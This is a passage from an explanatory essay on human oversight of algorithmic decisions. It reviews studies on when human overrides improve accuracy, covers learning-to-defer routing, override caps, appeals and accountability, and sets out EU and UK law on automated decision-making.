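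The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more encouraging study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because the people's and models' errors tended to cancel out, as in the combined forecasts described earlier. The researchers combined diagnoses that the people and the models had made separately, so no doctor could abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

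## Which working arrangements make overrides more accurate?

In the heart-sound trial, asking people to form a view before they saw the model's output did not make their overrides more accurate. Researchers have had more success changing what people see and which cases reach them.

### Showing people the model's reasons

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicants and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four combinations.

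The rationale helped because it sometimes contradicted itself. For example, an algorithm might refuse an applicant while listing a long record of punctual repayment among its main reasons. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that evaluators who noticed such inconsistencies were much more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and their disagreements were more likely to improve the decision. Showing the rationale barely changed how often people disagreed, but it made their overrides more selective. In signal detection terms, it seems to have raised $d'$ without much effect on $c$.

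Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too much made decisions worse, and differences between how people and the algorithm reached their decisions led to more disagreement without better results. Lu also says that the joint decisions rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. Such rejections are hard to count, however, because of the selective labels problem.

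A companion study, *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that people added value only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports that evaluators with limited information saw 12 items, such as income and payment history. Those with extensive information saw 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and spending on gaming cards. With extensive information, the default rate was 10.6% for people alone, 5.2% for the AI alone and 3.1% for people who saw the AI's explanations. The AI had relied heavily on gaming, which is more common among men, and the resulting gender gap narrowed when people reconsidered.

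A lender can also lower its default rate by refusing more applicants, so the fall from 5.2% to 3.1% is an improvement only if approvals stayed at a similar level. The result also differs from the average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, where explanations made no significant difference. Perhaps an explanation helps mainly when people have other facts to check it against. Gathering those facts costs money, and Lu advises companies with limited data to consider whether to spend their budget on better AI or more data.

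Another option is to ask a second expert. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose a system that predicts whether any of an organisation's experts would disagree with the model, and suggests one of them for a second opinion. They designed it for models that are trained on experts' assessments and tend to lose the variety of the experts' views. The second opinion takes up another expert's time. Also, an expert chosen for being likely to disagree will disagree with more correct recommendations, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of an error.

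### Advice designed around the person's response

The algorithm that would make the best decisions alone may not give the best advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) shows why with a model of a hiring manager. The algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it or give no recommendation. The manager, who has some private information, either follows the advice or ignores it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes the manager toward the opposite decision.

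Let $Y$ be the applicant's true ability, $R$ the recommendation, $D$ the decision the manager would make without one, and $\ell$ the harm done by a wrong decision. The company wants to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,R)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{complies}\} + \ell(Y,D)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{ignores, or gets no advice}\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The recommendation's accuracy therefore matters only in cases where the manager will follow it. If managers always use their own judgement for one kind of applicant, the designer can disregard those applicants and tune the advice to everyone else.

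In an online experiment, 1,083 people each reviewed 25 invented applicants and decided whether to hire each one. They knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only a personality type from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, along with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. A perfectly rational decision-maker using either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

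The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring types B to E, because at least half of the applicants of each type were good. The "complementary" algorithm gave the same advice except that it recommended rejecting type E. Without the engineers, fewer than half of the type E applicants were good. Participants who hired the engineers anyway and followed the advice for everyone else therefore did better with the complementary algorithm, even though it was no more accurate on its own. The two "triage" versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

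| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |

People overrode the complementary algorithm more often than the predictive one and got better results, so a company that tried to minimise its override rate would have picked the wrong algorithm. With complementary triage, a perfectly rational person would have made one mistake in 25, but participants made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute the gap partly to the complexity of the advice.

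The experiment was unusually favourable to this approach, because participants could look up exactly how role and personality type determined ability. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations gave a wrong answer to a question about how their algorithm worked. For those 376, the estimates were mostly too noisy to detect a benefit. The benefits were stronger among the rest.

In practice, a company seldom knows what information its managers have. For a company that has records only of managers' unassisted decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm to find cases where managers tend to go wrong and to recommend the alternative in those cases. This relies on managers being more willing to follow the advice when they would otherwise make a mistake. The doctors in the heart-sound trial often did the reverse and gave up correct answers. The company also has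 to save the algorithm's best decision separately to keep a model-only record, because some of the advice deliberately differs from that decision.

Better advice also can't help people who don't respond to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in which college admissions reviewers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. The two models placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but reviewers' decisions barely depended on which model's score they saw.

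### Letting the system choose who decides

Under an arrangement called *learning to defer*, the person no longer reviews every case. The system either decides a case itself or hands it to a person, having learned from past cases which of them does better on what. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which is to defer when

$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

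Here $x$ is the recorded information about the case, and the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer given $x$. The person can be right more often than this if they have private information.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays of three kinds, with these invented accuracy rates:

| Kind of image | Number | Model right | Radiologist right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 96% | 92% | Model |
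| Patient has an implant | 200 | 80% | 88% | Radiologist |
| Blurred | 100 | 60% | 55% | Model |

The model alone gets 892 right and the radiologist alone gets 875. Routing by the rule gets 908 right, and the radiologist reads only a fifth of the images. Sending the radiologist every image the model is unsure about, including the blurred ones, would get 903 right. Difficult cases should go to a person only if the person is better at them than the model, and the lending studies showed that people often are not.

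Most tests of learning to defer have used simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which assigns each case to either the AI or a radiologist, was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output, raised accuracy to as much as 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38% of the cases.

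That is a large gain, but 97.5% is the best result from many versions tested on a small set of images. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, because different people had read different images. One of the best versions used no information about an image except which condition it was checking for. Most of the benefit may therefore come from learning which conditions suit the AI, the radiologist or both together, which a hospital could write down as a short list. On two larger datasets, ordinary learning to defer beat both the person and the AI, and the version with the third option did better still. In those tests, however, the researchers had simulated the AI and its effect on radiologists.

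A router also has to adjust to changes in the person's accuracy. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the radiologist in the example above tires and gets only 78% of the implant images right, the old routing produces 888 correct results, fewer than the model alone.

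Mou and colleagues' system therefore estimates the expert's current reliability from recent results. It did better than ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed accuracy curves taken from real people labelling pictures. But the system gets evidence of the expert's accuracy only from cases it defers to the expert. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no direct evidence that the radiologist has recovered. A hospital could address this by sending the radiologist a few randomly chosen cases.

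The main drawback of routing is that nobody can override the system's decisions on the cases it keeps. If a model is confidently wrong about a new kind of patient, no doctor sees the mistake before it takes effect. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also warns of over-reliance on imperfect experts, error rates that differ between groups of people, and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision.

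### Caps, reasons and scores

Many organisations would rather let people override the model in any case, but control how they do it. Research at an American car-parts retailer, sponsored by CIMA, a professional body for management accountants, shows why they might prefer this. The retailer has nearly half a million parts, but an average store can hold only about 25,000. A model recommends what each store should stock, and a few managers can override it.

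According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, the managers overrode 48% of recommendations in one product category. Of all their decisions, 53% were right, about 10% were failures to intervene when they should have, and 38% were overrides they probably shouldn't have made. This suggests that only about one override in five was justified. If every unjustified override replaced a sound recommendation, always following the model would have been right about 80% of the time.

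The researchers found that managers' overrides improved decisions when demand was volatile or when managers had information missing from the model's historical data, as they might for a new product. AICPA & CIMA likewise write in a summary that the value of intervening depends greatly on whether analysts can get diverse information the model can't capture. But managers were only slightly more likely to override the model in such cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old part, and about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand.

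The finding about volatility may not generalize either. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 retail products and found that people helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. The two studies may be measuring different kinds of uncertainty. A person can help when demand is uncertain because the model lacks data, but not when nobody could predict it.

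A cap on the size of adjustments limits the damage from a bad one, but it also blocks large adjustments in broken-leg cases, where a person has the most to offer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues found that large adjustments to sales forecasts tended to help and small ones often did harm, so a minimum size would have worked better for those companies than a cap. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* points out that adjusting forecasts takes time and effort, some of which a minimum would also have saved.

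Capping the number of overrides can make them more accurate because people have to choose which ones to make. Suppose a manager makes 50 overrides a month. The 10 they feel surest about are right eight times, the next 20 are right 10 times, and the last 20 are right four times. Together, the 50 overrides fix 22 errors and create 28. With a cap of 10, the manager fixes eight errors and creates two. This works only if the manager is right more often when they feel more confident, and the cap will do harm in a month with 15 real emergencies. To allow for such months, a retailer could permit extra overrides with a colleague's approval.

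Written reasons let an organisation score different kinds of override separately. Suppose the retailer's records show the following, again with invented figures:

| Manager's reason | Overrides | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New part with little sales history | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Store owner asked for the change | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Recommendation looks wrong | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| **All** | **200** | **86** | **43%** |

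If the retailer looked only at the total effect of overrides, it would have grounds to ban them, but sorting them by reason shows that it should probably keep the ones for new parts. Recording the direction of each override is also useful. In the CIMA research, managers overrode recommendations about as often for independent stores as for company-owned ones, so a limit on the override rate would not have revealed that the direction differed. Only 7% of the overrides for company-owned stores were downward, meaning that the store stocked less than the model advised, compared with 37% for independent stores. Independent owners wanted to save cash and suspected the model of being a sales ploy, and managers who gave way to them often rejected parts that would probably have sold.

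Because of selective labels, the retailer can't score a manager's refusal to stock a part unless it stocks the part anyway in a few randomly chosen stores. The score should also measure what the organisation cares about. The lender that Chen and colleagues studied, for example, began evaluating its officers on loan quality as well as quantity.

For a retailer, the outcome that matters is usually profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could override the forecasts that fed into an inventory algorithm. Their changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The study also confirms that more accurate forecasts need not produce more profit. If missing a sale costs much more than holding an extra part, merchants can be wrong more often than the model and still increase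 profit. For the same reason, the managers in the CIMA research might have done better than their error count suggests, at least in company-owned stores, where they nearly always stocked more.

### Testing who has something to add

An organisation could also restrict overrides to people who have shown that they have useful information that the model lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this that uses pairs of cases that are identical in the model's data but that the expert treated differently. Suppose two patients have the same recorded characteristics, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If only the admitted patient turns out to need hospital care, swapping the two decisions would have made things worse. If the doctor had no extra information, such swaps would help about as often as they hurt.

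Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed admission by the researchers' definition. The doctors' decisions were 55% accurate, while admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been 60% accurate and would have missed almost nobody who needed care.

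Even so, the doctors clearly knew things the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. One possible reason is that the score doesn't include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more dangerous. A doctor can ask about them even when the patient's records don't mention them.

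Passing this test shows that experts have useful information, but not that their overrides improve results. These doctors passed and were still less accurate than a simple cut-off, though they may reasonably have cared more about missed emergencies than about unnecessary admissions. To benefit from their information, the hospital would have to combine it with the score. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, which is rarely quite true. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change students' outcomes. It checks whether those actions are related to students' later results in ways that administrative records can't explain. Such a relationship is necessary for expert targeting but doesn't prove it.

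The test can need many cases because most pairs are uninformative. With 100 pairs, only six were informative, and the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.061$). With 250 pairs, 13 were informative, 12 of those favoured the doctors, and the result was clearly significant ($p = 0.003$). Those 250 pairs required 500 patients, even though the effect was strong and the researchers pooled all the doctors' cases, so testing one doctor would take much longer.

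The same problem arises when an organisation scores a reviewer's overrides directly. Let $p_0$ be the share that must be right to break even and $p_1$ the reviewer's true share. For an 80% chance of detecting the reviewer's skill at the conventional 5% significance level, the organisation needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

overrides with known results. If both kinds of error are equally bad, $p_0$ is 50%. The last column assumes a reviewer who makes 50 overrides a year.

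| Reviewer's overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 | 16 years |
| 60% | About 190 | 4 years |
| 70% | About 47 | 1 year |

So a year or two of records can identify very good reviewers but not slightly good ones. Even the earlier example's 26 correct overrides out of 40 for new parts are just under two standard errors above half. An organisation that tests many reviewers will also find some who were merely lucky. Among 40 whose overrides are no better than coin tosses, about one will appear significantly skilled. A sensible precaution is to choose reviewers using the first half of their records and check them against the second.

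A company can more quickly identify which reviewers override accurately by giving all of them the same past cases, whose results it already knows. But a reviewer working from a file can't phone the borrower or question the patient, so this test may miss reviewers whose private information comes from such conversations.

### What the model should learn from overrides

Grove and Meehl's advice to add useful evidence to the formula applies when reviewers keep overriding a model for the same good reason. For example, if doctors often admit low-scoring patients who take blood thinners, the hospital can check whether these patients do worse than others with the same score. If they do, the hospital can start recording the medication for everyone and include it in the score, so that doctors no longer have to catch each case.

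*AskALCF* (2026) describes an AI support system for users of high-performance computers and a procedure for correcting its errors. A human reviewer identifies a recurring error and proposes one limited change to the system's rules or instructions. Before testing the change, the reviewer lists the exchanges it should improve and a control group of exchanges that should stay the same. The team then accepts or rejects the change based on the results. The control group matters because a rule that fixes one error can easily cause another.

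*VeriPhy* (2026) offers some evidence that lessons from human corrections carry over to new cases. VeriPhy looks for physical errors in the output of world models, which are AI systems that simulate how a scene unfolds. When people recorded flaws that the system had missed, its developers turned them into written lessons. With these lessons, the system found 375 of 502 flaws in new material, up from 340. These figures count only the flaws found, so they do not show whether false alarms also increased.

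Retraining a model to imitate people's overrides is much riskier. If the car-parts retailer did this, its model would learn to hold back parts that independent stores could have sold, producing the same bad result without any override. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–Algorithmic Bias* that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, both from personal preference and because of their beliefs about which groups repay. An earlier version, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), considers how such bias can pass into a model through its training data.

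A model trained on outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, doesn't copy reviewers' opinions, but their choices still affect which outcomes are in its training data. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 similar applicants, and loan officers approve 100 of them because a relative has promised to help with payments. Of those 100, 95 repay. If the lender retrains the model on repayment records that don't mention relatives, the records will show a 95% repayment rate for this profile, and the model may start approving all 1,000. If only 600 of the other 900 would repay, 305 of the 1,000 loans will default. The officers' overrides were sound, but they skewed the training data because the records omitted the reason for them. The lender can prevent this by recording the relative's promise as a variable, or by approving a small random sample of refused applicants to see how often they repay without such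 a promise.

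## Why keep a person who can overrule the system if accuracy does not improve?

Some reviewers do not improve accuracy even after an organisation changes what they see and which cases they handle, but there can still be reasons to keep them. People may be more willing to use a system that somebody can overrule. They may want someone to answer for its decisions and someone to appeal to. A person might also stop a disaster too rare to affect average accuracy. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that separates several such roles, since a person's presence means little until we know what they are there to do. Each reason rests on a claim about what people do, so it needs evidence just as a claim about accuracy does.

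### Advice with a banker's name on it

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested acceptance at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. Twenty-seven bankers then judged ten loans each, first alone and then with the network's risk rating, and had the final say over the advice.

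The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were, on average, three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.23$). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, but with so few bankers, a true drop of about eight points would also fit the data. The bankers had little chance of beating the AI because they saw only the seven facts about each loan that it had used.

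In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches received advice on ten of the loans. For each loan, they had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided before seeing the advice and again afterward. One group received the AI's advice. Another received advice from a banker who had worked with AI, and a third received the same banker's advice but was told only about the banker, not the AI. The AI's advice and the banker's advice were each right about seven of the ten loans.

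Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The banker's involvement was persuasive even when it didn't change the advice. On the four loans where the two sets of advice were identical, decisions matched it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% with the AI alone. The effect came mainly from the riskier loans, and hiding the AI's role made no significant difference. In a later online experiment, the researchers found no evidence that people followed the banker because they expected more accurate advice, but people seemed to find the advice more reassuring.

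Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. The gain in money was probably smaller than that suggests, because the estimate uses logarithms, which give great weight to losing everything. Suppose a customer keeps €100 by avoiding a bad loan and loses everything by making it. Avoiding that loss in eight more decisions out of 100 would produce the entire 45%, but would add only about €8 to the average payoff.

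The customers gained because the advice was fairly good. A banker who makes advice more persuasive without making it more accurate will also make bad advice more persuasive, and Yang and colleagues warn against applying their result to unreliable AI. The experiment also gave customers the bankers' most common answer for each loan but told them it came from one banker. A single banker's advice would probably be less reliable than this pooled answer but no less persuasive.

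### When more use makes up for less accuracy

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that people were more likely to choose a statistical model's recommendations if they could adjust them, but their predictions were then less accurate. In the experiment, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. They chose between the model's recommendations and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

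Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its answers and 73% of the time when they could. Those who could make changes did so in 63% of cases, and the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They were also more confident in their less accurate predictions.

Participants changed 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors, where a safeguard matters most, compared with 64% of the others. When they did change those recommendations, they made smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". But participants had only the student profiles that the model had used. A student who did much better than their profile suggested looked the same as one who didn't, so participants often couldn't tell that a recommendation was badly wrong. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about failures that a person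 could see, such as a record full of zeros.

The extra uptake in this experiment couldn't improve accuracy, because the alternative to the model was just as good. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how badly people do when they reject the model. Dietvorst and colleagues measured this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, using the same kind of maths forecasts. In their first experiment, only 32% of people chose a model that they had to use unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. With a limit of 2 percentiles, 68% of people chose the model, and with a limit of 10, 71% did, compared with 47% when they could make no changes.

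In their last experiment, people chose whether and how to use the model. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for those who relied on it unchanged, 17.9 for those who could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 20.25 for those who could use it as freely as they liked, and 24.5 for those who forecast without it.

Let $m$ be the model's average error, $a$ the error when people can adjust it, and $h$ the error of people who reject it. If the share of people using the model rises from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when they can adjust it, the average error across everyone falls when

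$$u_1(h-a) > u_0(h-m).$$

With free adjustment, $h-a$ is 4.25 and $h-m$ is 6.3, so uptake has to rise by about half before the organisation gains anything:

| Share who would use the model unchanged | Share who must use it if they can change it freely |
|---|---|
| 32% | 47% |
| 47% | 70% |
| 66% | 98% |
| 80% | No share is high enough |

These figures are rough because people chose their own method, and careful forecasters may have chosen differently from careless ones. But whatever the exact numbers, letting people change a model is most useful when most of them would otherwise refuse to use it. In this experiment, tightly limited changes hardly reduced accuracy, so almost any increase in use of the model was worthwhile.

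An employer that can require its staff to use a model doesn't need to allow harmful overrides to win their acceptance, unless staff would otherwise ignore the model, as many British doctors did with the AI stethoscope.

Letting people change the model may also be useful even if it is only temporary. In the last experiment, 30% of people who had been able to modify the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. An organisation could therefore allow small changes at first and phase them out. People who could modify the model also reacted less to learning how large the errors had been. This helps keep a good model in use after it makes mistakes, but the risk is that people would keep using a bad model too.

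### Who answers for a bad decision?

When a system causes harm that no individual chose or foresaw, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls these cases "responsibility gaps". Giving someone the final decision seems to close the gap, because that person can explain what happened and face the consequences.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that keeping a person who can overrule the system can put responsibility on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

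One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the early blame fell on the operators. A control-room light had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over within seconds.

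Blame can also be partly deserved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. She could probably have prevented the death if she had watched the road. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had relied on one person to keep watching the road when she had nothing to do nearly all the time. Punishing the driver did not settle whether the company's arrangement was reasonable.

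In other cases the person has no real power. *De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) retells a story from Antonio Aloisi, a researcher whose flight was overbooked. The staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the waiting list, without considering anyone's circumstances. They were there to help, but the procedure left them little to do except announce the result.

Companies can shift responsibility to each other in a similar way. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of the UK Parliament, finds that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and the same principle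 makes sense inside an organisation. A reviewer should answer for errors they had the information, time and authority to correct, and the people who designed the job should answer for the rest.

### Someone to appeal to

A passenger who would miss a funeral had no useful way to enter that fact into the airline's algorithm. A person with authority could have listened and might have changed the order of the list. The chance to contest a decision has value even if the decision doesn't change, because people usually want to know that someone has considered their side.

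Appeals can also improve accuracy where routine review makes it worse. Suppose a ride-hailing company's system suspends 1,000 drivers for fraud, 50 of them innocent. A reviewer reinstates 60% of the innocent drivers whose cases they see, but also 10% of the guilty ones. Reviewing every case would reinstate 30 innocent drivers and 95 guilty ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 115. If the reviewer sees only appeals, and 40 innocent drivers and 110 guilty ones appeal, 24 innocent drivers and 11 guilty ones would be reinstated, lowering the number of wrong decisions to 37.

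| | Innocent drivers reinstated | Guilty drivers reinstated | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Review of all 1,000 suspensions | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Review of the 150 appeals | 24 | 11 | 37 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in each row. Appeals help because innocent drivers are more likely to file them, which raises the share of wrong suspensions among reviewed cases from 5% to 27%. Drivers may also provide information only they have, such as the reason for an odd-looking trip, which should make the reviewer more accurate than the table assumes.

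Appeals have weaknesses too. In the example, ten innocent drivers never appeal, perhaps because they don't know how or don't have the time. If a wrongful suspension is more than 14 times as bad as a wrongful reinstatement, reviewing every case does less harm than relying on appeals. Appeals also reveal only wrongful suspensions, since a fraudster whom the system missed has no reason to complain. People also can't contest an automated decision if they don't know that a system made it. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that people should know when AI plays a part in decisions about them and have redress if something goes wrong.

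### Insurance against rare failures

Accuracy comparisons can miss the value of having someone who can stop a system. If a payment system fails disastrously once in 20 years, a one-year trial will probably not include such a failure, and the reviewer will seem to add expense without any benefit.

Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster in a given year, $s$ the chance that the reviewer stops it, $L$ the loss it would cause and $c$ the yearly cost of the reviewer, including their pay and their mistaken overrides. Keeping the reviewer is worthwhile on average when

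$$p \times s \times L > c.$$

A reviewer who costs £200,000 a year and has a 20% chance of preventing each £50 million loss is worth keeping if such losses would otherwise happen more than once every 50 years. If the chance is only 2%, they would have to happen more than once every five years.

Arguments for keeping a person as a last line of defence often assume that $s$ is high, but few participants in the heart-sound trial noticed that their system had stopped working. A disaster may be easier to recognise, but a reviewer who has seen nothing unusual for years may be slower to believe that one is happening. An organisation can estimate $s$ by giving the reviewer faulty recommendations in unannounced drills and blocking them from taking effect.

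The organisation can also reduce $c$ by giving the person a narrower power. Someone who can halt the whole system but can't alter individual decisions has far fewer chances to do everyday harm. The organisation should also compare this person with an automatic limit, such as a cap on the total value of payments per hour, which doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

### Do oversight rules protect people or the system?

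Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rule. He examined 41 of these rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and found, according to Crick, that they often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they can't reliably perform. The policies may then provide false reassurance. By promising that an official will check every result, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm that it couldn't defend on its merits, even if the official can't correct the algorithm's faults.

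The savings-bank experiment gives this argument some indirect support, because adding a banker made customers more willing to follow advice that was no more accurate. If human involvement reassures the public in the same way, it can win acceptance for a system that doesn't deserve it. The public does seem to want this involvement. Sele and Chugunova's participants mostly liked algorithms, but when asked how often a person should monitor important automated decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average answer was 75.

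Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of human review mostly accept that it is unreliable, but think institutions can improve it. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people as well as between a person and a machine. A professional who sees a precise-looking risk score may stop asking colleagues for their opinions, and so lose the disagreements that keep their judgement sharp. Professionals also need to work with developers, who can fix faults that individual overrides cannot. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), in Crick's summary, similarly considers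 the organisation's competence, information and incentives as well as the individual reviewer.

These replies are compatible with Green's remedy, because an agency that has built good working relationships should be able to show the results. But Banks's argument is mainly theoretical and doesn't establish how many more errors reviewers would catch under better conditions. The disagreement matters most while that evidence is missing, when Green would have the agency wait. Waiting is safer if the agency would adopt the algorithm only because of the promised oversight. If the agency would use it anyway, even a weak reviewer may be better than none, provided that the reviewer's own mistakes do less harm than the errors they catch would have done.

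### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

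An organisation might try to escape the article by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes European guidelines that rule out "fabricating human involvement" for this purpose. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data.

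In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people could be left without an explanation of their score, because the lender often couldn't give one and the scoring company wouldn't have to.

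Regulators have imposed large penalties under Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, and that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that there was no human review between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. Because nobody reviewed the decisions, the case offers little guidance on the harder question of how good a review has to be.

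The UK loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. These have applied since February 2026. Organisations can now fully automate most significant decisions, though tighter limits remain for those that use sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, organisations must tell the people affected about such decisions and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For many decisions, British law therefore relies on something closer to the appeals row of the table than to review of every case.

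These safeguards apply only when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". In guidance on recruitment, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, treats involvement as meaningful when people make the final decision about every candidate, including those with low scores. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count. An employer with a real but ineffective reviewer therefore falls outside Article 22C, so a candidate may be rejected after a poor review and have no right under that article to a better one.

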